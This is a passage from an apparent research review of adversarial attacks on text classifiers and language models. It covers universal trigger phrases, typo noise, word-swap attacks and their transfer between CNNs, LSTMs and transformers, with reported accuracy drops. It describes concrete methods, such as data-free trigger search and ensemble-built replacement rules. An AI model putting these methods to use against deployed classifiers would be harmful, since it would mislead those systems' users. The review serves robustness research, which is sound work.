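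They then skipped the gradient search and used words with high PMI as triggers. One model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". An attacker with the training data could therefore find strong SNLI triggers just by counting words.

On entailment pairs, some of the damage comes from adding any extra word, whatever its associations. Verma and Agarwal took triggers found on ESIM, an LSTM-based model, and tested them on ELECTRA-small, a transformer. The triggers cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.23% to 25.78%, and random words cut it to 71.20%. An extra word can introduce something the premise doesn't mention, which is a reasonable ground to doubt entailment. On neutral pairs, random words cut accuracy only from 86.70% to 83.98%, while the triggers cut it to 25.76%.

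The triggers worked less well on contradictions in both studies. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot add words from every premise. This would explain why triggers rarely produce the answer "entailment", but it would not rule out a change from "contradiction" to "neutral". Verma and Agarwal offer a compatible explanation, arguing that contradictions often contain giveaway words of their own, which outweigh the trigger word.

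### When word counts are not enough

A high PMI doesn't prove that a model uses a word as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* by editing suspicious patterns out of MultiNLI texts while trying to keep the correct answer the same. If the model relied on a pattern, its probability for the associated label should fall when the pattern is removed. Of ten patterns associated with a label in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, which has the same basic design but different pre-training, relied on six. Neither model relied on one of the strongest patterns, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when that pattern was present.

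A word can also be associated with a label because it is real evidence for that label. On two sentiment datasets, Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 words or patterns strongly associated with a label, and found that BERT used none of them as a shortcut. They expected this, because words like "dull" express a negative opinion. Their method is better suited than PMI to separating shortcuts from real evidence, although its edits can also change other things in the text.

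Behjati and colleagues attacked an LSTM trained on AG's News. Adding the word "abandonware" to the start of every article cut its accuracy from 93.42% to 49.72%. Two words, "stellarators non-OS", cut it to 30.05%, and ten words cut it to 25.01%, the accuracy a classifier would get by assigning every article to the same one of the four topics. Nearly all the trigger words came from science and technology, the topic the model switched to. Adding five random words lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points.

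"Abandonware" is good evidence that an article is about technology, so the association the model learned is reasonable, but the model gave this one stray word more weight than a whole article about football. Behjati and colleagues suggest that technical words are especially powerful because they rarely occur in other topics. When they used one word to push articles towards a chosen label, accuracy fell to 55.65% for science and technology but stayed between 79% and 85% for the other three labels.

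Simple word counts explain much less for reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure how strongly each question type was associated with the words near its answers. "Because" ranked first for "why" questions and appeared in the trigger, but other trigger words never occurred near such answers in the data. Triggers built from high-PMI words did only slightly better than the false answer alone. The models seemed to look for an answer of the right type. When the researchers cut each question to its first word, such as "who", the triggers succeeded 96% to 100% of the time.

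### Why another task should be harder

The link between "nobody" and contradiction comes from how crowd workers wrote SNLI, and "abandonware" is evidence that an article is about technology but is no evidence of whether a film is good. We should therefore not expect a trigger that exploits one dataset's artefacts to work on another task.

Two datasets for the same task are more likely to share an artefact than datasets for different tasks. Gururangan and colleagues found that negation was associated with contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses for both datasets under similar instructions. But "outdoors" was associated with entailment only in SNLI, whose premises were photo captions.

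This prediction applies to triggers that work through word-label associations, and the reading-comprehension results show that not all triggers do. Testing it requires trying the same phrase on a separately trained model for another task. The test also needs random words for comparison, since Verma and Agarwal's random words lowered scores on entailment pairs by 19 points without exploiting any particular artefact.

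### Finding triggers without the data

If the associations are stored in the model's weights, an attacker shouldn't need the training data to find them. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, tested this with an attack that uses only the model. They began with a string of "the"s and used gradients to change the words to maximise the model's confidence in a given label. The resulting strings, which they call class impressions, are not real sentences. One for "positive" begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". They then ran the usual trigger search on a few hundred of these strings.

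On SNLI, a search that used no real data found the trigger "nobody", which cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from about 91% to 0.06%. A search on real data found the same word. On SST, the data-free search found "useless endurance useless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, as did a trigger found with real reviews. Keeping the training data private therefore offers little protection from this attack if the attacker has the model. The SNLI result is better evidence of a learned artefact, because "useless" expresses an opinion and could also affect a human reader's answer.

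Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, added one small vector $\delta$ to the vector of every token in every text, instead of changing the words. They chose $\delta$ to maximise the average loss while keeping its length below a limit $\epsilon$. They did this separately for BERT classifiers fine-tuned on four tasks. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 58.5% on film-review sentiment and from 91.8% to 49.9% on QNLI, a task based on questions and Wikipedia text. A random vector of the same length changed accuracy on either task by less than half a percentage point.

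The shift was small in that it left most of each token's nearest neighbours unchanged (about 84% of the nearest five on the sentiment task). A classifier can thus make errors on many inputs when every token moves slightly in one direction, even if no token becomes a different word. However, an attacker who can only submit text cannot add this vector.

Gao and Oates tried to turn universal shifts inside the model back into word changes, for a task that judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In one example, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", and the classifier switched to "unacceptable", which is correct for the new sentence. The evidence for a universal shift is therefore stronger inside the model than in readable text.

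### Triggers that look like ordinary English

A phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to notice, and a filter for rare words would catch it. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, point out that the phrase's words occur an average of 14 times in the SST training data, compared with about 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews.

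They used a text generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, to look for less conspicuous triggers. Their search adjusts the numbers rather than the words to raise the classifier's loss, and keeps the numbers close to their starting values so that the output still resembles normal text. They ran the search from 256 starting points and chose a trigger that combined low classifier accuracy with a good fluency score from GPT-2.

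Adding the trigger phrase "combined energy efficiency" to negative SST reviews cut an LSTM's accuracy on them from 82.57% to 19.96%. The best eight-word trigger of this newer kind reduced accuracy to 8.55%, while one from the older method of Wallace and colleagues reduced it to 2.85%. The newer triggers were somewhat weaker, but human raters found them more natural than the older ones in 77.78% of comparisons. When raters saw a trigger together with a review, they called the text natural in 44.27% of cases for the newer triggers and 22.84% for the older ones, compared with 83.11% for unaltered reviews.

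Natural phrases are more likely to change the correct answer. On SNLI, adding "some black women taking the photo last month" to the start of the hypothesis reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.00%. But the phrase may introduce people and events that are absent from the premise, so a careful reader could also reject entailment. The sentiment results are more convincing because Song and colleagues excluded sentiment words and energy efficiency has no bearing on a film's quality.

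Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, used a simpler method to produce readable phrases. They kept the original gradient search but allowed only certain grammatical patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun. They also penalised phrases that GPT-2 found improbable. An attack that produced "irredeemably disgusting garbage" cut accuracy on positive SST reviews from 91% to as low as 4%. Triggers such as "fearlessly captivating vulnerability" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%.

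Both phrases express strong opinions, a problem Wallace and colleagues had tried to avoid by excluding sentiment words. A reader who sees "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of a favourable review may well call the whole text negative or mixed. Even "bad bad bad" reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 38%, and a search that picked words at random and kept the most damaging ones reduced it to 11%. The experiment shows that grammatical triggers are easy to produce, but it doesn't establish that they work without changing the text's sentiment.

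### A second dataset for the same task

Song and colleagues also tested whether their triggers worked on a model trained on different data. They trained two LSTMs of the same design, one on SST and one on IMDB, and tried each model's triggers on the other. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Correct label | Found on SST, tested on IMDB | Found on IMDB, tested on SST |
|---|---|---|
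| Positive | 28.85 | 33.67 |
| Negative | 18.13 | 30.05 |

The triggers caused substantial losses of 18 to 34 points on IMDB, so some of what each model had learned was common to both datasets. This was a favourable test, since both datasets consist of English film reviews with the same two labels. On the SST model they were made for, the best eight-word triggers caused larger losses of 62 points on positive reviews and 74 on negative ones. The effect on IMDB was perhaps smaller because its reviews are much longer, so a short phrase makes up less of the text.

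## Do typos and other generic kinds of change harm every task?

A fixed procedure, like a fixed trigger string, can be applied to many texts. Anyone can swap two letters in a word, put a review into capitals or add an unrelated sentence to it without knowing what question the model will answer. These changes require no gradients, labels or access to the model, so we might expect them to work on every task.

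*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit with 20 universal transformations and 60 task-specific ones, covering 12 tasks. The universal transformations can be applied to text for most tasks, but they do not necessarily harm performance on all of them.

| Transformation | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | universal | "Ireland" becomes "Irland" |
| Keyboard slips | universal | "word" becomes "worf" |
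| Scanning errors | universal | "like" becomes "l1ke" |
| Letter case | universal | the whole text becomes capitals |
| Words with several parts of speech | only for labelling parts of speech | "an apple on the desk" becomes "an imponderable on the desk" |
| Reversed opinion | only for sentiment about one named item | "Tasty burgers" becomes "Terrible burgers" |

"Imponderable" is still a noun in that sentence, so the correct part of speech stays the same, but the swap would ruin the text for most other purposes. Reversing the opinion tests whether a model notices a real change. The result isn't an adversarial example, because the correct answer changes too.

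None of these transformations queries the model. The toolkit keeps attacks that do, such as TextFooler, in a separate category.

### The same change on different tasks

Gui and colleagues tested ten models on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations, using a collection of news stories. Common misspellings cut the average F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of marked names that are right, from 91.3 to 77.7. Typos also sharply lowered scores on judging the sentiment expressed about a named item.

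In *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*, Gui and Zhang show that the harm to a single BERT model on the named-entity task depends heavily on the type of change. Its F1 score fell from about 91 to 88.6 with altered punctuation, 87.0 with irrelevant text added, 79.0 with keyboard slips and 78.8 with typos. Changing the letter case cut it to 40.8. Capital letters are one of the best clues to a name in English, so changing them removed much of the evidence for this task.

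Added sentences also hurt some tasks more than others. On the named-entity task, joining several texts lowered the average F1 score only from 91.1 to 89.5. An added sentence cut accuracy on MultiNLI from 87.1% to 61.5%, and the share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD from 74.6% to 28.3%. A reading-comprehension model has to pick one stretch of the passage, and an extra sentence adds another candidate, whereas a named-entity model can often label a word from its immediate neighbours. However, Gui and colleagues built the added text differently for each task, so the tasks themselves may not explain the whole gap.

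A model that is more robust than another on one task may not be on a different one. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, used TextFlint to test GPT-3.5, an early prompt-based model, with three worked examples in each prompt. Adding sentences to SQuAD passages cut GPT-3.5's F1 score from 89.6 to 68.0 and a fine-tuned BERT's from 87.1 to 32.5. But on MultiNLI, an added sentence cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 72.1% to 41.0%, not far above the one in three expected from guessing, while BERT's fell from 84.4% to 55.3%.

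### Identical errors on five tasks

To compare tasks fairly, an experiment has to apply the same changes to all of them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) did this with seven character-level changes, including missing letters, swapped letters and common misspellings, and seven word-level changes, such as repeating a word or altering a verb's tense. The table gives their results for BERT with at most one change per text.

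| Task | Score on clean text | Loss from character changes | Loss from word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 92.2 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| Type of question | 90.4 | 15.8 | 8.8 |
| Named entities | 92.6 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| Choosing an answer to a question | 91.6 | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 82.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Scores fell on every task, and fell most on sentiment analysis. Moradi and Samwald conclude that question answering was affected least, but with character errors, BERT lost less on sentence similarity than on question answering. The tasks use different scoring measures, so small differences between them mean little. Further errors did less damage than the first. Allowing up to four character changes per text, instead of one, raised the loss on sentiment analysis only from 17.4 to 21.3 points.

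In one of their examples, a classifier based on RoBERTa correctly labelled a question about the length of Alaska's coastline as asking for a distance. When the question was misspelt as "What is the lenght of the caostline of the state of Alaska?", the classifier labelled it as asking for the name of a state. The misspelling had changed "length", the word that showed what kind of answer was needed, but not "state".

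A person can still read that question easily. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to judge texts with character changes or one of three mild word changes, and 94% of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. Most of the models' mistakes on such texts were therefore real.

### Typos in large language models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, applied the same three kinds of noise to four tasks. Models answer yes-or-no questions about a passage in BoolQ, pick the more sensible way to do something practical in PIQA, predict how a text continues in HellaSwag, and solve school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The first two kinds of noise changed a random 10% of words, either by replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. The third inserted fillers such as "um" and left the original words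 unchanged. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Task | Clean | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
| PIQA | 79.7 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 79.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.6 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K | 68.6 | 55.7 | 44.4 | 68.2 |

Zhu and colleagues describe multi-step mathematics as the most vulnerable task. That is true for swapped letters, which lowered GSM8K scores by 24 points, but keyboard slips lowered scores slightly more on PIQA and HellaSwag than on GSM8K. Fillers, another generic change, did almost no harm on any task.

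Larger commercial models also made more mistakes when the text contained typos. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 across the four tasks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with keyboard slips and to 85.8% with swapped letters.

Some, but not all, of the accuracy lost on GSM8K comes from noise that changed the numbers in a problem. Swapping the digits of "48" to make "84" creates a different problem with a different answer, so a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. In a sample of problems that the models had originally solved, 77% of answers became wrong when character swaps changed a number, compared with 33% when they didn't.

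Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) left numbers unchanged in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* and found much smaller losses. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Neighbouring-key typos lowered scores by 4.2 percentage points on GSM8K, 4.1 on TruthfulQA (multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions), 1.5 on writing computer code and 1.4 on difficult science questions. Swapping letters lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.8 points on every benchmark. Removing capitals and punctuation lowered scores by 4.5 points on code and at most 2.2 elsewhere. Results typically varied by two to four points across models and runs, so the smallest of these losses may be zero.

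Accuracy held up until about 12% of the words contained an error and then dropped quickly, by 30 to 40 points on GSM8K once every word had one. Several errors in one word did more harm than the same number spread across different words, since readers and models can often work out a lightly misspelt word from its context. Three edits in each of 20% of the words were about twice as damaging as one edit in each of 50%.

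Protecting the numbers can't explain why Zhu and colleagues also found losses of 16 points on PIQA. Their own results also vary widely. In the main test, swapped letters cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%, but in a separate experiment with the same model, benchmark and error rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%. The size of the loss depends on details of the set-up, so no single figure for the harm done by typos is reliable.

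It is also unclear whether longer reasoning helps. With a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4's average loss from keyboard slips rose from 9.3 to 14.7 points. But Hu and colleagues found that reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's loss from neighbouring-key errors from 6.8 to 1.8 points on 164 mathematics problems. The two tests used different models and tasks, and only Hu and colleagues protected the numbers from typos.

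### Why some tasks suffer more

A misspelling can turn one common token into several rarer ones, as when a model has a single token for "explains" but not for "expkains". Zhu and colleagues found that these rarer tokens also draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention away from the rest of the text.

Breaking up words isn't enough to cause much harm, though. In a small test on Llama-3.3-70B, simulated scanning errors split more words than swapped letters did, but they lowered accuracy on GSM8K only from 95% to 91%, while swapped letters lowered it to 79%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen pieces like those the scanning errors produced.

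The damage also depends on whether the rest of the text supplies the information in the misspelt word. A passage in BoolQ may give several clues to the answer, while a mathematics problem usually states each quantity once. To test this, Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and misspelt either the irrelevant part or an equally long part that was needed for the solution. Errors in the irrelevant part lowered scores by 2.5 points, compared with 21.0 for errors in the relevant part, though some of the larger loss may again come from altered numbers.

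The same explanation would fit the older results, because a sentence from a film review may contain only one word of opinion, and a short question only one word that shows its type. Work in other languages gives a similar ranking. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, a 2025 comparison of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models, reports that Qwen's performance on natural language inference barely changed with 10% noise, while mathematical reasoning was highly susceptible.

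*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) treats its heaviest setting as a stress test because so many typos can make essential information unrecoverable. A wrong answer at that setting may therefore result from missing information rather than a weakness in the model.

### Random errors and chosen errors

All the noise so far fell on words at random or by a fixed rule. An attacker who can query the model can instead look for the word where an error does the most damage. Suppose a text has $n$ words, and let $d_i$ be 1 if misspelling word $i$ makes the model answer wrongly and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of success is then

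$$\text{random: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \qquad\qquad \text{chosen: } \max_i d_i.$$

Random typos can reduce average performance only slightly even if almost every text has a weak point. For example, if a 40-word problem contains two words that make the model answer wrongly when either is misspelled, a typo in a random word causes an error 5% of the time, but an attacker who targets one of those two words always causes an error.

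TextFooler's word swaps did far less damage when Jin and colleagues had it pick the words at random. Gan and colleagues (2024) found that a few adversarial typos were enough to reduce reasoning performance substantially, as cited in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026).

Gui and Zhang's results also show a large gap for BERT on named entity recognition. Random typos lowered the F1 score to 78.8, while BERT-Attack, which queries the model to choose its edits, lowered it to 24.0. But BERT-Attack replaces whole words, which can change the meaning or remove a name, so choosing where to edit accounts for only part of the difference.

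Typos are no longer a generic attack once the attacker has to choose which words to misspell. The words whose misspelling makes the model fail are in different places in each text, so a rule such as "misspell the seventh word" would do no better on average than choosing a word at random. The attacker has to search again for every input, as with synonym swaps. Knowledge of the task can replace some of the queries, as when Zhu and colleagues misspelt only the parts of a problem that mattered to its solution. But which parts matter depends on the question, and a typo that stops a model from solving a mathematics problem may leave the topic of the same text clear.

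## Do CNNs, LSTMs and transformers fail on the same changes?

The words that matter in a text depend on the model as well as the question. TextFooler makes new edits for each model, so researchers have to test one model on the edits made against another, without changing them, to find out whether CNNs, LSTMs and transformers share weak points.

BERT is usually the hardest of the three to attack directly, but the gap is wide only when the attacker faces tight limits. In *BeamAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and Wu (2023) ran six word-swapping attacks on film-review sentences. The attacks succeeded on 82–98% of texts against BERT and 83–100% against a CNN and an LSTM. *LimeAttack* allowed only 100 queries per text and changes to at most 10% of the words. Under these limits, its own attack succeeded on 49.9% of texts against a CNN, 47.6% against an LSTM and 29.2% against BERT.

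### Moving edits between 63 models

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained 63 classifiers for each of two datasets, MR and AG's News. Sixty were CNNs, LSTMs or bidirectional LSTMs with one to six layers, and the other three were BERT and its variants RoBERTa and ALBERT. Each of the 60 took words, characters or both as input. The word-based models started with either random word vectors or pre-trained ones (GloVe, word2vec or fastText). The models that took both words and characters used ELMo, a pre-trained network that gives a word different vectors in different contexts.

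Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per dataset with PWWS and with the genetic attack, allowing only WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech. For each model, they picked 500 edited texts that fooled it and tested the other models on them. The transfer rate is the share of these texts that the second model misclassified. It includes texts that the second model would have misclassified without the edit, so it may overstate how often the edit caused the error.

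They then varied one model property at a time to see how much each affected transfer. For a baseline, they trained two copies of the same model from different random starting weights and tested edits made against one copy on the other. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between this baseline and the transfer rate when the two models differed in one property.

| Property that differed | PWWS, AG's News | PWWS, MR | Genetic, AG's News | Genetic, MR |
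|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation (words or characters) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation mattered most, followed by architecture, word vectors and depth. The order is the same under both attacks, but the gaps under the genetic attack are so small that the evidence for this ranking comes mainly from PWWS.

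One of their measurements suggests why tokenisation matters so much. They tried eight replacements for "Storage" in a news headline, and five of them, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", had exactly the same effect in the word-based models. Those words were probably missing from the vocabulary, so they all got the same "unknown" vector. A rare synonym can therefore remove a word's meaning for every word-based model at once, while a character-based model can still use the letters.

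### Why BERT's edits travel further than edits made for other models

The next table gives the transfer rates between architectures on AG's News under PWWS, in per cent. The rows show the models that the edits came from, and the columns show the models that received them.

| Edits made against | LSTM | Two-directional LSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
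| Two-directional LSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

More than half of the edits failed to fool another model, even one with the same architecture. CNNs and LSTMs each misclassified about a third of the texts edited to fool the other. Most edits made against CNNs and LSTMs failed on the BERT family, but edits made against the BERT family fooled CNNs and LSTMs about twice as often as the reverse. Yuan and colleagues say that edits made against BERT transfer slightly worse than others, but in this table they fooled LSTMs slightly more often than edits made against CNNs did.

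Yuan and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how many words each model relies on. They measured a word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" marker, as PWWS does. In the headline "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update", most models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while the BERT family relied on more of the words. Changing one or two keywords can therefore flip an LSTM's prediction, while BERT can still use the remaining words to predict correctly.

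An edit that flips BERT's prediction may have to change more of the text, which would make it likely to change the keywords that other models rely on. Some figures from Zhu, Zhao and Wu fit this explanation. PWWS changed 13.2% of the words in film-review sentences to fool a CNN and 14.7% to fool BERT. In full-length IMDB reviews, it changed 2.2% for the CNN and 5.0% for BERT.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-attention, because the BERT models also differ from the others in their pre-training and in splitting rare words into pieces. None of the 63 models is a transformer trained from scratch on whole words.

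Tokenisation seems to explain part of BERT's advantage. Edits made against word-based models fooled character-based CNNs and LSTMs 21–22% of the time, not much more than the 17% for the BERT family. Pre-trained word vectors alone made little difference, with average transfer rates of 38.4–41.3%, compared with 41.5% for random word vectors. These results don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from BERT's architecture and how much from its more extensive pre-training.

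Smaller experiments also found partial transfer. In *LimeAttack*, edits made against BERT lowered the accuracy of a CNN and an LSTM on MR from around 80% to about 58%. The researchers also gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 20 edited sentences from each of five attacks on BERT, and only 10–20% of them reversed its answer.

*Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) collected replacement rules from attacks on a CNN trained on Amazon reviews and applied them to two other models. Changing two words lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 85.9% on the CNN, from 89.1% to 85.2% on an LSTM and from 93% to 90.4% on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The LSTM lost almost as much accuracy as the CNN.

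Transformers don't always fail on the same changes either. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) illustrates this with three altered versions of one short text, which fooled BERT and another transformer, ELECTRA, but not DistilBERT. ELECTRA's confidence in the wrong label was only 50.3–52.7%, so even a slightly different model might have classified them correctly.

### Edits that fool many models at once

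An attacker can get better transfer by attacking several models together. Yuan and colleagues averaged the models' output scores and searched for edits that fooled the combination. To choose the members of this ensemble, they used a genetic algorithm that maximised

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\ \max_{s \in S,\, s \neq t}\ \min_{a \in A}\ r(s,t,a),$$

where $S$ is the ensemble, $T$ the pool of models, $A$ the set of attacks and $r(s,t,a)$ the transfer rate from model $s$ to model $t$ under attack $a$. For each target, the formula takes every member's worst result across the attacks and keeps the best of those. It therefore favours a varied ensemble in which at least one member's edits transfer well to each target.

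One six-model ensemble for AG's News contained three LSTM-type models, two CNNs and RoBERTa. Edits made against an ensemble transferred better than edits made against a single model, and in some cases better than edits transferred on average between two copies of the same model. Adding models beyond the sixth brought smaller gains.

Yuan and colleagues then used the ensemble to build a list of word replacements. They tried every permitted swap in every training text, measured how much it lowered the score of the correct label and raised the others, and averaged the results for each pair of words. To attack a new text, they looked up its words in the list and made the most damaging swaps first, changing up to 30% of the words. This requires the text's correct label but no queries to the target model, whereas PWWS needed about 176 queries per text on AG's News and 98 on MR. The table gives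 attack success rates in per cent.

| Target | Rules, AG's News | PWWS, AG's News | Rules, MR | PWWS, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | 69.0 | 69.1 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| An LSTM | 75.9 | 64.1 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| A CNN | 75.1 | 76.1 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| BERT | 33.0 | 33.2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |

The list did about as well as PWWS on AG's News, though BERT remained much harder to fool. All 63 models misclassified one news item after "keep" became "preserve" and "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush". The story was still about politics, so these were real errors.

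The MR results are less convincing. One rule replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews, which makes them less positive, and changing 30% of a short sentence can alter its sentiment much more. Rules based only on how often words occurred with each label in the training data succeeded on 79.0% of MR texts and 39.6% of AG's News texts. Dataset artefacts may therefore account for much of the transfer, especially on MR.

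Yuan and colleagues repeated the whole process for SNLI, and the new rules also worked on three models outside the pool. The rules succeeded on 72.4% of texts against the LSTM-based ESIM, 73.8% against Decomposable Attention and 68.4% against XLNet, a transformer. TextFooler scored within two points of the rules on each model. However, synonym swaps are more likely to change the correct answer in entailment, so some of these successes may not be model errors.

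### Triggers are most effective against CNNs

Word swaps fooled CNNs and LSTMs at similar rates, but triggers show a clearer difference between the two. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked an LSTM, a CNN and a model with a single self-attention layer. For each model, they used the search method of Wallace and colleagues to find three-word triggers intended to make it classify positive reviews as negative or news on other topics as "business". The table shows the percentage of texts for which this worked, excluding those whose correct label was already the target. SST-2 is the two-label version of SST.

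| Dataset and word vectors | LSTM | CNN | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, not pre-trained | 53 | 100 | 43 |
| SST-2, GloVe | 43 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-2, BERT | 43 | 25 | 16 |
| Yelp, not pre-trained | 55 | 100 | 15 |
| Yelp, GloVe | 81 | 91 | 97 |
| Yelp, BERT | 16 | 24 | 10 |
| AG's News, not pre-trained | 30 | 100 | 2 |
| AG's News, GloVe | 30 | 88 | 0 |
| AG's News, BERT | 0 | 4 | 0 |

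Without pre-trained vectors, the CNN failed on every text in all three datasets, while the self-attention model was the most robust. GloVe vectors removed that advantage on both sentiment datasets but not on AG's News. FastText vectors gave similar results. Triggers succeeded against the self-attention model on 100% of SST-2 texts, 98% of Yelp texts and 10% of AG's News texts. Li and colleagues conclude that pre-trained word vectors can introduce their own vulnerability, but they don't establish why it appears in sentiment classification but not in topic classification.

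### How a phrase can overrule a CNN

The CNN's results make sense given how it combines its scores. Li and colleagues' version had 24 filters, and like Kim's it kept only the highest score from each one. Placing a trigger in front of a review leaves every window of the original review intact and adds some new windows. The highest score for a filter can therefore stay the same or go up, but it can't go down. If $z_j(x)$ is the highest score that filter $j$ gives to any window in text $x$, then for a trigger $t$

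$$z_j(t;x) \geq \max\{z_j(t),\, z_j(x)\}.$$

The left side can be larger only because a few windows contain words from both the trigger and the review.

In an invented example, a CNN has one filter that detects praise and one that detects criticism. It classifies a review as positive if the praise score is higher than the criticism score. A trigger scores 0.1 for praise and 4.0 for criticism.

| Review | Praise | Criticism | Difference before | Difference after |
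|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly positive | 2.0 | 0.3 | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Positive | 3.5 | 0.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| Very positive | 4.5 | 0.0 | +4.5 | +0.5 |

The trigger raises the criticism score to 4.0 for every review, and nothing in the review can lower it. Only a review with a praise score above 4.0 keeps its label. If the search finds a trigger that scores higher than every review's praise score, it will work on all of them. A word swap may not work on every review, because it removes only the windows that contained the old word, and the effect depends on which windows had the highest scores in that text.

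This explanation is inferred from the architecture, and Li and colleagues didn't test it directly. It assumes that a word has the same vector in every context and that the trigger doesn't push the end of the text past a length limit. The first assumption fails with BERT vectors, because an added phrase can change the vector of every word in the review. The CNN was much more robust with these vectors, and triggers succeeded on only 4–25% of texts.

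### Running memory and self-attention

An LSTM has no equivalent rule that preserves a high score. After it reads a trigger at the start of the text, its gates update the memory at every later word. If they kept 90% of a value at each step, only 12% of the trigger's original contribution would remain after 20 words. If they kept 99%, 82% would remain. How much real gates keep depends on the words, so a trigger's influence may last through one review and fade in another. Li and colleagues classified each text from the LSTM's final state, so the trigger's effect had the whole review to fade. The LSTM that Wallace and colleagues attacked also read the text backwards, and that pass reached the trigger last.

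The weights in a self-attention layer add up to 1, so the more weight other words get, the less is left for the trigger. Suppose 20 ordinary words each have an attention score of 0 and a trigger word has a score of 2. The layer exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the trigger word gets $e^2/(e^2+20)$, or 27% of the weight. With a score of 6, it would get 95%. Self-attention can therefore dilute a trigger, but it can also let one word dominate the text, which may be what happened in the sentiment models with GloVe vectors.

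Li and colleagues argue that self-attention makes a model less dependent on single words, because each word's vector draws on the whole text. In a small test on SST-2, they used five words strongly associated with a label as one-word triggers. These succeeded on 10–20% of texts against the LSTM, 10–50% against the CNN and none against the self-attention model. But the self-attention model had only one layer, making it much simpler than a full transformer such as BERT, and they say that larger models still need testing.

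Transformers aren't always more robust than LSTMs. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) attacked machine translation systems by replacing up to three words with others that had similar vectors. The transformers appeared less robust to these swaps than the LSTMs, though the researchers didn't investigate why.

### Do shared word vectors matter more than shared architecture?

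Li and colleagues also tested whether triggers transfer between models. They divided each trigger's success rate on the new model by the success rate of a trigger made for that model, so 100% means the two worked equally well. On SST-2, a trigger found on an LSTM with GloVe vectors reached 82–100% on CNNs and self-attention models with GloVe or FastText vectors, but only 2–12% on models with BERT vectors. On Yelp, a trigger found on the same kind of LSTM transferred less well to models with FastText vectors. It reached 31% on a CNN and 73% on a self-attention model with GloVe vectors, but 7% and 0% on the same architectures with FastText.

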